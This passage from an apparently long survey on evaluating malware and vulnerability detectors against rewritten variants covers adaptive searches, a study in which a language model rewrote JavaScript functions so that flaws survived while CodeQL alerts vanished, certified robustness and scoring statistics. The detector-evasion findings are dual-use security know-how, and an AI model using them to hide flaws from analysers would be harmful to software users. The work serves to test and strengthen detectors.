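One variant that the detector misses proves that the minimum is 0, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the minimum is higher, because testers with more queries, knowledge or money might have found one.

*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) gives two reasons why a search may fail. First, there may be no undetected variant to find. Suppose a toy detector flags every program with at least three function calls, and the tester may only add lines. Every variant of a flagged program still has at least three calls, so the detector flags it too. Second, even if undetected variants exist, no single finite number of steps is enough for every seed, detector and search method. In a particular case, a search can still settle whether an undetected variant exists if V(m) is small enough for the tester to try every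 member, as it was in some of Rubin and colleagues' work on network attacks.

Rullo also ran 11 search methods against the malware classifier MalConv, starting from five malicious files in each of 57 families. Individual methods failed to find an undetected variant for between 3.5% and 99% of the files, while all 11 combined failed for 1.7%. A tester who had used only the least successful method could have mistaken its failure for the classifier's robustness. However, Rullo did not run the variants to check that they still worked, so the share of files without a working undetected variant may be higher than reported.

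Adding search methods or transformations helps only if they differ from those already in use. *Auto-SPT* (2025) describes a search for the rewrites that most disturb clone detectors. Expanding an older set of transformations from 12 to 16 barely strengthened the search, while a newer set was still diverse with 20.

A search that rarely succeeds may be broken, so it needs a control. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a detector that its owner updates every month. Their search made up to 40 trials at each of six stages, had access to the detector's score but not its internal workings, and could enlarge a file by at most 5%. It succeeded on only 13% of the malicious files. As a control, they ran the same software against another detector, MalConv, and it succeeded on over 90%, so the low figure reflects the first detector rather than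 a fault in the software.

The tester's knowledge of the detector matters as much as the number of trials. Li and colleagues fooled the model every time when they had full access to it and altered its numerical input directly. Because they tested in feature space, this result does not show that the minimum over V(m) is 0.

The number of queries a tester allows can also change the conclusion of a test. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, attacked a classifier before and after retraining it on variants. For one malware family, successful searches took an average of 16 queries before retraining and 932 after. A tester who stopped at 100 queries might have concluded that the retrained classifier had no weakness left. These averages also leave out failed searches, so it is more informative to report the share of seeds with an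 undetected variant after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries.

Some detectors have budgets of their own. Zhu and colleagues varied how much an AI agent could spend looking for a vulnerability. Its success rate on the original code levelled off at 63.3% with a $2 limit. On rewritten code it kept rising until $4, then levelled off at about 41.7%. Part of the loss at $2 was therefore due to the spending limit, but most of it remained when the limit was raised. A tester should fix and report both the test's budget and the detector's.

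### The CodeQL study

The study by Cao and colleagues, the earlier example of preserving only the flaw, most clearly compares edits aimed at a detector with edits made without it in mind. CodeQL follows untrusted data from source to sink, but it relies on hand-written models of how data passes through library functions instead of analysing the functions themselves. If a model is missing or incomplete, CodeQL loses track of the data and raises no alert.

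The researchers started with 259 source-and-sink pairs that people had marked in JavaScript packages with publicly disclosed flaws. CodeQL reported a matching path for 173 of them. The researchers dropped one whose code was compressed and unreadable, leaving 172. Most of these involved flaws that let a visitor reach files outside a permitted folder or run system commands.

For each path, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 received CodeQL's alert and the functions along the path, but not CodeQL's rules or library models. The researchers asked it to choose one function and rewrite it as a plausible piece of maintenance that kept the flaw but removed the alert. It made three independent attempts per path. This is a mild form of adaptive test, since the model could use the detector's output to decide where to edit but not to check whether an edit had worked.

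| | Model saw the alert | Model only refactored |
|---|---|---|
| Valid attempts | 514 | 516 |
| Attempts that removed the alert | 70 (13.6%) | 0 |
| Paths that lost their alert at least once | 26.2% | 0% |
| Median number of lines changed | 3 | 14 |

The 514 attempts cost about $23 in total, or $0.51 for each path that lost its alert. The success rate per path rose from 13.6% with one attempt to 21.1% with two and 26.2% with three, so more attempts would probably have raised it further. Cao and colleagues therefore treat 26.2% as a lower limit.

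In the comparison run, the same model rewrote the same functions to make them more readable, without being told about the flaw or the alert. These edits were larger, yet CodeQL kept every alert, so the location of an edit mattered more than its size. Zero losses in 172 paths are compatible with a true loss rate of up to 2.2%. The comparison run was less varied, because its three attempts on a function usually produced similar refactorings. A language model's refactoring may also differ from what human maintainers do.

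#### The manual audit

To confirm that the flaws had survived, one author traced whether untrusted data could still reach the sink in all 514 attempts. A second author checked all 70 successes and a random 10% of the rest. If a rewritten function used a library that its file did not import, they added the import and ran CodeQL again to avoid counting broken code as a miss.

This audit was stricter with successes than with failures, so it may have missed some lost alerts but is unlikely to have counted many that were not real. It covered the path of the data and did not include building working exploits, so the result is evidence that CodeQL should still have raised an alert, not that an attacker could have exploited every rewritten package.

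#### The gaps as a repair list

For each success, the researchers restored one piece of the original code at a time until the alert came back. All 70 cases traced to one of seven gaps, which fall into four kinds:

| Kind of gap | Number of gaps | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| The model of a library function covers some of its results but not others | 1 | 43 |
| The model recognises a function only in some of its usual forms | 3 | 21 |
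| A function has no model, although a closely related one does | 1 | 3 |
| The core analysis loses track of the data | 2 | 3 |

Most of the losses thus came from functions that CodeQL's developers had already modelled. General-purpose rewrites would have revealed almost none of these losses. In 119 attempts, the model mainly passed data through extra variables or unpacked it into new ones, and CodeQL kept the alert every time.

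Developers can use the list to see what to repair, and they can rerun the 70 rewrites after each change. All 70 still removed the alert in the newer CodeQL release that the researchers tried. Some omissions may be deliberate, because a model that follows data into more places can also raise more false alarms. Developers therefore also need to test any repair on harmless code.

#### A second analyser

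The researchers then gave the same rewrites to ODGen, an independently built analyser that also follows data through a program. Of the 43 rewrites that had evaded CodeQL and whose original flaw ODGen could detect, 32 (74%) also evaded ODGen. ODGen missed only 24% of the rewrites that had failed to evade CodeQL, so a general sensitivity to rewriting does not fully explain the result.

But the 74% is less general than it looks. One rewriting strategy accounts for 31 of the 32 cases, nearly all of them involve the same class of flaw, and the two tools stop tracking the data for different internal reasons. Adding a third tool, njsscan, which matches code patterns, did not solve the problem. Of the 30 successful rewrites that could fairly be tested on all three tools, 16 evaded all three.

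### The case for each kind of test

The main argument for a fixed suite is that it tests every detector on the same variants, so the tester can compare detectors and repeat the test next year. Critics reply that attackers do not choose variants at random. If one easy rewrite always evades detection, an average detection rate of 99% offers little protection against an attacker who knows that rewrite.

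That reply is convincing for malware, but much variation has no hostile purpose. A team that wants to know whether routine maintenance will hide flaws from CodeQL learns more from the comparison run than from the 26.2%. The answer might differ for another detector, since everyday rewrites made without regard to the vulnerability did lower the success of AI agents in the study by Zhu and colleagues. A team can't infer either kind of result from the other.

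Adaptive tests are the natural choice when attackers will keep trying to evade the detector. Jurečková and colleagues give their simulated attacker full access to the classifier, citing Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should hold even if the enemy knows how it works. A developer may object that real attackers see only a verdict and that a service can limit their queries. The tester can run the search at several levels of access and report the results for each, which avoids having to settle which level is realistic.

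Comparing detectors is harder in an adaptive test because each detector faces different variants. If the tester also attacks only the files that each detector flags, the seeds differ as well. Li and colleagues therefore attacked only malicious files that all nine versions of their detector flagged at the same false-positive rate. Kim and colleagues chose some of their seeds in a similar way. Requiring all nine versions to flag a file left Li and colleagues with only 54 files in one month at the strictest setting. Because the detectors recognise these files most confidently, the attacks' success rates may be lower than for malware in general.

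A search also depends more on the validity check. It keeps any variant that removes the alert, and a variant can do that by breaking the program or repairing the flaw. Invalid variants that would be rare in a random suite can therefore be common among a search's successes, so the audit in the CodeQL study was essential.

The two methods work well together. *Fool Me If You Can* tested the same six models with both a large set of variants and a guided search. A tester can also add the variants that succeed in a search to a fixed suite, as Cao and colleagues in effect did when they ran their rewrites, unchanged, on other tools. Those variants are not a random sample, so the tester should score them separately instead of including them in the average.

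### Training on the suite

Once a tester publishes a fixed suite, developers can train on its variants or on the transformations that produced them. The score then rises, but it no longer indicates how the detector will handle other rewrites.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, measured this effect on six models that classify C functions as vulnerable or harmless. They used 11 transformations, such as renaming a function or inserting code that never runs. For each transformation, they trained a model on code changed by it, then tested the model on code changed by the same transformation and on code changed by each of the others.

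Without the extra training, the transformations lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 2.5 points on one dataset and their F1 by an average of 4.3 points on the other. Training on the same transformation that the test used recovered 69.0% and 66.2% of these losses, while training on a different one increased them by 30.2% and 77.5%. The original losses were small, so these percentages represent changes of only a few points. Even so, a developer who had trained on the published transformation would have seemed to have solved most of the problem.

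Risse and Böhme mostly trained on one transformation at a time, and more varied training can work better. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes a program that learns to alter Android malware and produces many different variants as it learns. Classifiers trained on those variants also resisted a different attack that was not used in their training, although their initial performance on ordinary files fell.

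An adaptive test is harder to train for because it generates new variants against the retrained detector. Jurečková and colleagues did this for three families of Windows malware. After one round of retraining on successful variants, they ran the search again. In a separate experiment, they alternated between searching and retraining for several rounds. The table gives the share of test files for which the final search succeeded:

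| Family | Before retraining | After one round | After repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of retraining was nearly enough for Mokes but barely helped with DCRat. For DCRat, the search kept producing a full batch of 155 new variants each round for three rounds, then suddenly stopped succeeding. A developer who gave up after two rounds would have concluded that retraining did not work.

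The researchers overstate their result when they conclude that their method exhausts the attacker's search space. They used the same search tool for training and testing, so the zero success rates are weak evidence about attacks that use other tools. Judging by the percentages, they also tested only about 50 malicious files per family, and zero successes in 50 files is compatible with a true success rate of up to 5.8%.

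Li and colleagues did test whether training against one method protects against another. Training on rewritten programs gave no protection against direct changes to the model's input, and training on those changes gave no consistent protection against rewritten programs. Training can also have drawbacks. Using rewritten versions of recent malware cut the search's success rate from 13% to 5% with only minor drawbacks. Adding rewritten versions of older malware cut it to 3%, but detection of unmodified malware dropped by 32–44% and each monthly update took 18.4 hours to prepare instead of 0.76.

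A tester can slow this loss of value by keeping some transformation families unpublished and replacing hidden suites from time to time, as discussed in the section on routine assessment.

### Proofs of robustness

A proof can cover every variant in a defined set without generating any of them, so developers cannot train the detector towards a particular sample. It is difficult to define a set that is close to V(m) and that a proof can cover.

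One approach is randomised smoothing. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* describes a classifier that makes 50 randomly altered copies of a file's feature vector, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small change to the vector cannot reverse it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such guarantees, gives the formula for the standard version, which adds normally distributed noise to the input:

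r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₀) − Φ⁻¹(p₁))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₀ is a lower confidence limit for the winning label's share of the vote, p₁ is an upper confidence limit for the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The verdict stays the same for any change to the vector shorter than r. If σ is 1, p₀ is 0.9 and p₁ is 0.1, then r is about 1.28.

This guarantee suits photographs better than programs. A photograph has to look the same to a person after the change, so limiting the size of the change makes sense. A malicious program only has to behave the same, and adding a thousand unused instructions may move its feature vector far beyond r without affecting what it does. *Position* states in its full title that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

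#### Monotonic detectors

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, limit the kinds of transformation instead of their size. Let M be the set of permitted transformations, and write P ⪯ P′ if some sequence of them turns program P into P′. A detector computes features φ(P), gives them a score f(φ(P)) and flags the program if the score is at least τ. It is robust for M if

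f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ whenever P ⪯ P′

A program that scores above the threshold stays above it after any permitted transformation if no such transformation lowers a feature and the score never falls when a feature rises. This follows because P ⪯ P′ implies φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), and therefore f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)). The toy detector that counts function calls meets both conditions when the tester may only add lines. A detector that flags programs in which at least a tenth of the lines contain a call does not meet both, because adding blank lines lowers the proportion.

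Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features of Windows programs whose values are hard to lower without the source code, such as the number of imported functions. The guarantee covers any number of permitted changes (mostly additions) to the finished file. It does not cover changes made by someone with the source code, who can remove an import or restructure the program.

They compared monotonic models with ordinary ones on these 40 features and on the several thousand features of EMBER. To measure resistance, they ran eight search methods on 200 malicious files that each model had detected, limiting each search to 60 seconds. The AUC again measures how well the scores rank malicious files above harmless ones.

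| Model | Features | AUC | Files that resisted every search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 40 chosen | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotonic neural network | 40 chosen | 69.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary decision trees | 40 chosen | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic decision trees | 40 chosen | 76.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary decision trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic decision trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |

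On the chosen features, every search failed against both the ordinary and monotonic networks. The evidence for the ordinary network is that eight methods failed within a minute each, whereas no sequence of permitted transformations can ever succeed against the monotonic one. Gaining that guarantee lowered the AUC by 20.9 points to 69.0%, which is too low for most practical uses. The monotonic trees on EMBER lack this guarantee, because many EMBER features are proportions that an addition can lower.

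The loss of accuracy is not inevitable. Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one if its features are first processed suitably, so the problem is to find that processing. For example, if a program replaces calls to one function with calls to an equivalent one, the count for the first function falls, but the sum of the two counts stays the same and is safe to use. Their system ERDALT learns such combinations from examples of successful attacks. It reached an AUC of 93.0% on EMBER, and 96.0% of files resisted every search. The proof applies to ERDALT only if the training examples include every effect that a permitted transformation can have on the features. Gimenez and colleagues cannot be sure that they do, so they call the system "empirically robust" rather than certified.

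Robustness in this sense also protects only the verdict "malicious". With a monotonic detector, adding code to a harmless program can raise its score but never lower it, so the program could be wrongly flagged. A certificate should therefore be reported with the false-positive rate on transformed harmless programs.

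## Turning the results into a score

At the end of a test, the tester has a verdict for every seed and every variant and must reduce them to a few numbers. Each number leaves out some information, as an invented example shows. A fixed suite contains 100 malicious seeds and ten valid variants of each. Detectors A and B each flag 900 of the 1,000 variants. A misses all ten variants of ten seeds, whereas B misses one variant of every seed. On the unmodified seeds, A misses the same ten and B flags all 100.

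### Measures of detection

Let K be the number of seeds and m the number of variants per seed. D(s) is 1 if the detector flags seed s and 0 if it does not, and D(v) does the same for a variant v. The simplest measure is the miss rate over variants:

miss rate = 1 − (1 / (K × m)) × Σ D(v), summed over all variants

The plain average is 10% for both detectors, because it ignores whether the misses fall on a few seeds or on all of them. It also gives more weight to seeds with more variants. The 2004 study made 31 variants of one virus and 5,592 of another, so the results for the first virus would have barely affected a plain average over all the variants. A tester can weight the seeds equally by calculating a rate for each seed and averaging those rates.

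The change from the seed's result takes the original verdicts into account:

change = detection rate on variants − detection rate on seeds

A detects 90% of both, so its change is 0. B falls from 100% to 90%, a change of −10 percentage points. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* uses the same subtraction with F1 instead of the detection rate. The tester should publish both rates along with the difference, because a drop is easy to misread on its own. Huynh, Huynh and Trinh (2026) write in their survey, *Toward Robust Malware Detection*, that classifiers with a detection rate above 94% "dropped sharply (55-65%)" on malware that had initially evaded antivirus products. This could mean a fall to 55–65%, a fall by 55–65 points to about 29–39%, or the loss of 55–65% of the detections, which would leave about 33–42%.

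A small change can also consist of larger changes that cancel out. In the run of the clone-detection study in which GPT-OSS-20B gained 0.31 points of F1 on BigCloneBench, its answer went from right to wrong on 3.5% of the pairs and from wrong to right on 4.0%. A measure of consistency counts both:

consistency = share of variants for which D(v) = D(s), where s is the variant's seed

A scores 100% and B scores 90%. A's errors on ten seeds don't lower its score because it is wrong about those seeds every time. Some detectors, particularly those that use a language model, can also give different results for the same input. The tester should run each seed unchanged at least twice to see how often this happens.

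To isolate the effect of rewriting, the tester can leave out seeds that the detector never recognised:

loss among detected seeds = missed variants of flagged seeds / all variants of flagged seeds

The loss is 0/900, or 0%, for A and 100/1,000, or 10%, for B. A detector can have a low loss even if it catches very little. For example, one that flagged only five of the 100 seeds, along with all 50 of their variants, would have a loss of 0%. The number of seeds flagged should therefore be reported with the loss.

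Worst-case detection per seed is the share of seeds for which the detector flags every variant tested:

worst-case detection = (1 / K) × Σ min D(v)

The minimum is over the variants of one seed, and the sum is over all seeds. A scores 90% and B scores 0%, although their miss rates are equal. However, a seed with one missed variant counts the same as a seed with ten, so B would still score 0% if it missed every variant.

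Worst-case detection also falls as the suite grows. A detector that flagged each variant independently with probability 0.9 would flag every variant of a seed 35% of the time if there were 10 variants (0.9¹⁰), but only 0.5% of the time if there were 50 (0.9⁵⁰). Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of variants per seed, made in the same way. Even then, each score is only an upper limit on worst-case detection over all valid variants.

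### Detection against intensity

Suppose the ten variants of each seed run from the lightest rewriting to the heaviest, and B always misses the heaviest. B's detection rate is then 100% at the first nine levels and 0% at the tenth, while A's is 90% at every level. A plot of detection rate against rewriting intensity, often called a security evaluation curve, shows this difference, but the area under the curve does not, because both detectors average 90% over the ten levels.

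Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, used such curves to choose between eight spam filters. The filters combined two kinds of linear classifier, a support vector machine and logistic regression, with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. The researchers trained them on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. A linear filter gives each message the score

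g(x) = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, wᵢ is the weight of that word, and w₀ is a constant. In this study, a message counted as spam if its score was at least 0.

Intensity was the maximum number of words the simulated spammer could add to or disguise in each message. The spammer knew the weights and made the most effective changes first, so each point on the curve shows the worst case for that number of words. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve between false-positive rates of 0% and 10%, which is proportional to the average share of spam caught over that range.

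The eight filters performed very similarly on unmodified spam, so an ordinary benchmark gave no strong reason to prefer any of them. As the number of changed words rose, their performance declined at very different rates, and logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed clearly ahead. All eight reached zero somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words, so testing only at 0 or only at 50 would have missed the difference.

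The result depends on the unit used to measure intensity. Changing ten words alters a short message much more than a long one. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* measures intensity as the share of feature groups disturbed by noise. At 40%, the ordinary classifier still detected 86.97% of the malware and the smoothed one 99.62%, but nobody can translate 40% into an amount of rewriting in a file. Each point on a curve of detection against intensity is also an average over seeds, so the curve can't show whether the seeds missed at one level are also missed at the next.

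### Why variants of one seed are not independent evidence

A's verdicts on 1,000 variants look like a large sample. But its ten verdicts on any one seed are always the same, so nine of them add no information. (Antivirus testers make a similar point when they say that repacking old samples does not create new ones.)

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the tester repeated the test with other seeds of the same kind. For a proportion p based on n independent observations, it is

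SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A's standard error, calculated over the 100 seeds, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3.0 percentage points. If the tester wrongly treats all 1,000 variants as independent, the result is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the correct interval is 84.1% to 95.9%, while the wrong one is 88.1% to 91.9%.

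Most detectors fall between complete agreement within a seed and complete independence. The intra-cluster correlation ρ describes where. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, define it for patients grouped by medical practice:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between groups and σ_w² is the variance within them. In a variant test, each seed and its variants form a group. ρ is 1 if a detector always gives the variants of a seed the same verdict, as A does, and 0 if its verdict on one variant doesn't help predict its verdict on another.

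The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*Assessing the burden of dengue among household members in Alaminos, Laguna*, a medical survey, assumed three people per household and a ρ of 0.4, which gives a design effect of 1.8. For A, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 1 = 10. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of √10, from 0.95 to 3.0 points. The effective sample size is 1,000 / 10 = 100 variants.

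*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more typical value from tests of language models. One test has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the same structure as a suite with ten variants per seed. The standard error was 1.62 points after accounting for the grouping and 0.86 without doing so. The ratio is 1.88, which implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05.

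A tester can use these numbers to decide whether to add seeds or variants. With a ρ of 0.28 and a detection rate of 90%, a suite of 100 seeds with ten variants each has a standard error of 1.8 points. Making 100 variants per seed would reduce it only to 1.6 points, while doubling the number of seeds and keeping ten variants each would reduce it to 1.3.

For B, the standard error over seeds is zero because every seed has the same detection rate, which would not happen with a real detector. Even an estimate with no sampling error would apply only to the transformations in the suite.

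#### Resampling by seed

Testers can calculate an interval for almost any measure by resampling whole seeds. Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC curve*, describe the procedure for repeated blood tests on the same pigs. Applied to a variant suite, it has three steps:

1. Draw K seeds at random from the K in the suite, putting each one back after drawing it. Some seeds will appear more than once and others not at all.
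2. Take every variant of each drawn seed, with its verdict, and calculate the measure.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Pang and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data with 100 subjects and six observations of each. When observations of the same subject were very similar, a nominal 95% interval from resampling single observations contained the true value only 55% to 65% of the time. Resampling whole subjects raised this to about 94%. When the observations were almost unrelated, both methods worked and gave intervals of nearly the same width, so resampling by group loses little precision when it is unnecessary.

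*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free software library that resamples by group. Seeds from the same malware family are not independent either, so the tester should resample whole families.

Resampling cannot estimate uncertainty when every seed has the same outcome. B's worst-case detection is 0% in every resample, so the interval would have zero width. Worst-case detection has one yes-or-no outcome per seed, so a standard interval for proportions applies instead. The Wilson interval, which the same library calculates, is 82.6% to 94.5% for A and 0% to 3.7% for B.

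#### Comparing two detectors

If two detectors face the same suite, the tester should compare them seed by seed. Suppose the developer of A releases a new version that flags all variants of 96 seeds, including the 90 that A already handled, an improvement of 6 points. Treating the two results as unrelated gives a 95% interval of −1.0 to 13.0 points, which leaves open whether the new version is better. The per-seed differences are 1 for six seeds and 0 for the other 94, which gives an interval of 1.3 to 10.7 points. Miller recommends this paired method because the same inputs tend to be difficult for different detectors, and subtraction cancels out that shared difficulty.

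Comparing many detectors or transformation families makes chance findings more likely. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance of at least one "significant" difference even if no real differences exist. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer statistically significant. The answers to individual questions were not public, so the analysis could not use the paired method, which might have confirmed more of the gaps.

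### Thresholds and false positives

The tester must fix the threshold before the test, at a stated false-positive rate. Otherwise, the tester could make almost any detector look robust by lowering the threshold until the detector flags the variants it missed. To set a rate of 0.1%, the tester can score 10,000 harmless files that are in neither the training data nor the suite and choose the threshold that exactly ten of them exceed. With only ten files above the threshold, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.05% and 0.18%. If a commercial product doesn't let the tester adjust its threshold, the tester should use the default setting and measure the resulting false-positive rate.

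*One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports detection rates at a stated false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, its best detector of malicious software packages, an XGBoost classifier, caught 95.27% of the malicious packages in the test set and 24.3% after the researchers transformed them. Without the false-positive rate, a reader could not tell how many harmless packages a user would have to check to get those detections.

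#### Why 1% may be far too high

Suppose a company scans a million files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious ones. The share of alerts that are real is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of files that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Real alerts per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
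|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | 90.0% |

The table keeps detection at 90% to isolate the effect of false positives, although in practice a higher threshold would also miss more malware. At a false positive rate of 1%, staff would investigate about 11 false alarms for every real one. Huynh and colleagues propose evaluating malware detectors at a rate of 0.1% or less, and give one alert per 1,000 harmless files as an example of an acceptable limit.

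Measuring such low rates takes large samples. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent harmless files with no false alarms. Thirty harmless seeds with 100 variants each would not be enough, because variants of the same seed are not independent.

#### False positives after rewriting

The stated false-positive rate applies to unmodified harmless files, and rewriting can raise it, as packing did in the 2020 study. The tester should therefore publish the false-positive rate on transformed harmless inputs, at the same threshold, beside the miss rate. Suppose B flags 0.1% of harmless programs before rewriting and 3% after. If 50,000 of the company's harmless files each day had been through similar tools, those files alone would cause 1,500 false alarms a day instead of 50.

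Biggio and colleagues describe a similar problem in biometric security. They considered a system that checks a person's face and fingerprint, with a threshold at which it accepts 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. At the same threshold, it would accept about 10% of impostors who could perfectly imitate the user's face and about 70% of those who could perfectly imitate the fingerprint. An error rate measured on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't predict the error rate on altered ones.

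### Timeouts, crashes and refusals

Detectors do not always return a verdict. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, note that a sandbox may crash when a program calls certain system functions, and a static analyser may fail to extract features from a malformed file. They add that the complete system must still return a decision, so its developers have to define what happens after a failure. A language model can also refuse to analyse code that looks malicious.

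Suppose A's ten missed seeds include four on which it always runs out of time. Of its 100 unflagged variants, it then labels 60 harmless and gives no verdict on 40. The miss rate depends on how the tester counts those 40:

| Scoring of the 40 timeouts | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| As misses | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Left out | 60/960 = 6.25% |
| As detections | 60/1,000 = 6% |

How to score a timeout or refusal depends on what the system does with the file in use. A timeout on a malicious file is a miss if the system then lets the file through, and a detection if it blocks the file. If the system blocks files after a timeout, a timeout on a harmless file must count as a false positive. If A also ran out of time on 30 of 10,000 harmless variants, blocking them would add 0.3 percentage points to its false-positive rate, three times the 0.1% limit. The tester should count refusals that send a file to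 a human analyst separately from detections and misses, along with the work they cause.

Leaving failures out of the score is reasonable only if the tester caused them, for instance through a network fault, and even then repeating the run is better. Otherwise a detector could improve its score by crashing on difficult variants. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* compares only inputs that a detector processed both before and after rewriting, and reports how many there were. The comparison therefore uses the same inputs before and after, but the resulting score omits failures that the rewriting caused.

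Some variants slow a detection system without escaping detection. Ponte and colleagues describe systems that check signatures first, which takes hundredths of a second, then run a static model, which takes fractions of a second. The system passes files that the model scores below a lower threshold, blocks those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a sandbox, which often takes several seconds. A rewrite that moves a file from the top range to the middle one may still be detected, but the system takes longer to do it. For such a system, the tester should record which stage gave the verdict and how long it took.

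### Combining transformation families

Suppose now that the ten variants of each seed come from ten transformation families, one from each, and that B always misses the variant with inserted calculations. B then detects 100% of the variants in nine families and 0% in the tenth, while A detects 90% in every family. There are three common ways to combine these results:

| Method | Detector A | Detector B |
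|---|---|---|
| Average over families | 90% | 90% |
| Worst family | 90% | 0% |
| Weighted by frequency, if inserted calculations make up 2% of real variants | 90% | 98% |
| Weighted by frequency, if they make up 40% | 90% | 60% |

Averaging over families gives each family the same weight, however many variants it has, which is usually better than pooling all the variants. SCT, for example, has 35 replacement transformations but only four that reorder code, so a pooled average with equal numbers of variants per transformation would mostly reflect the replacement results. But equal weights are also arbitrary, because splitting one family into two would double its weight relative to the others.

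The result for the worst family is the natural score to use if an attacker can find the weakness and keep using it. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) breaks its results down by five kinds of rewriting. One detector, Rwarmor, was about 59% accurate when the researchers reordered calls to system functions. An average would have hidden this weakness. However, accuracy combines misses with false positives, so it doesn't show which of them increased.

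The lowest of several estimates tends to be too low. If a detector's true detection rate were 90% in all ten families, and each estimate had an independent standard error of 3 points, the lowest estimate would average about 85%. The tester can correct for this by using half of the seeds to find the worst family and the other half to measure it.

Weighting by frequency estimates how many variants the detector will miss in practice:

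weighted detection = Σ w_f × d_f, summed over families f

Here d_f is the detection rate in family f and w_f is the family's share of real variants, with all shares adding up to 1. In the example, B scores higher than A whenever inserted calculations make up less than 10% of real variants. Testers rarely know these shares. They can estimate them for routine maintenance from the history of software projects, but for malware any estimate may soon be out of date. Biggio and colleagues explain that ordinary evaluation assumes that future data will resemble the data already collected, and that an adversary who adapts to the detector breaks this assumption. If malware writers learned about B's weakness, they would use inserted calculations more often, and that family's share would rise.

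A tester should therefore publish the result for every family and mark the worst one. For accidental changes, a weighted average is also useful if the tester states the weights and their source.

### A sample results table

The table below summarizes the example, using invented figures. The suite has 100 malicious seeds with ten variants each, one from each transformation family, and 10,000 harmless seeds with one variant each, divided equally among the same families. The tester set both detectors' thresholds beforehand at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, using other harmless files. Each detector had 60 seconds per file, and a timeout counts as not flagged.

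| Measure (invented figures) | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious seeds flagged | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Malicious variants flagged | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Standard error, calculated over seeds | 3.0 points | 0 points |
| Change from the seeds' result | 0 points | −10 points |
| Loss among detected seeds | 0 of 900 (0%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Consistency | 100% | 90% |
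| Worst-case detection per seed, with 95% interval | 90% (82.6–94.5%) | 0% (0–3.7%) |
| Detection in the worst family | 90% (all families equal) | 0% (inserted calculations) |
| Detection weighted by frequency, with inserted calculations at 2% | 90% | 98% |
| Timeouts on malicious variants | 40 | 0 |
| Harmless seeds flagged | 10 of 10,000 (0.10%) | 10 of 10,000 (0.10%) |
| Harmless variants flagged | 12 of 10,000 (0.12%) | 300 of 10,000 (3.0%) |
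| Timeouts on harmless variants | 30 | 0 |

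## What a failed variant test shows about a detector

A miss rate describes how often a detector fails but not why. Many studies go on to explain the failures with an argument like this:

1. The variant has the same label as its seed.
2. A detector that recognised the behaviour behind the label would give both programs the same verdict.
3. The rewriting changed the verdict.
4. The detector therefore relies on surface features, meaning properties of a program's form that have no bearing on its label.

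If two programs have the same true label and the detector gives them different verdicts, one verdict must be wrong, whatever the cause. More evidence is needed to show that the detector relies on surface features.

### Is the label right?

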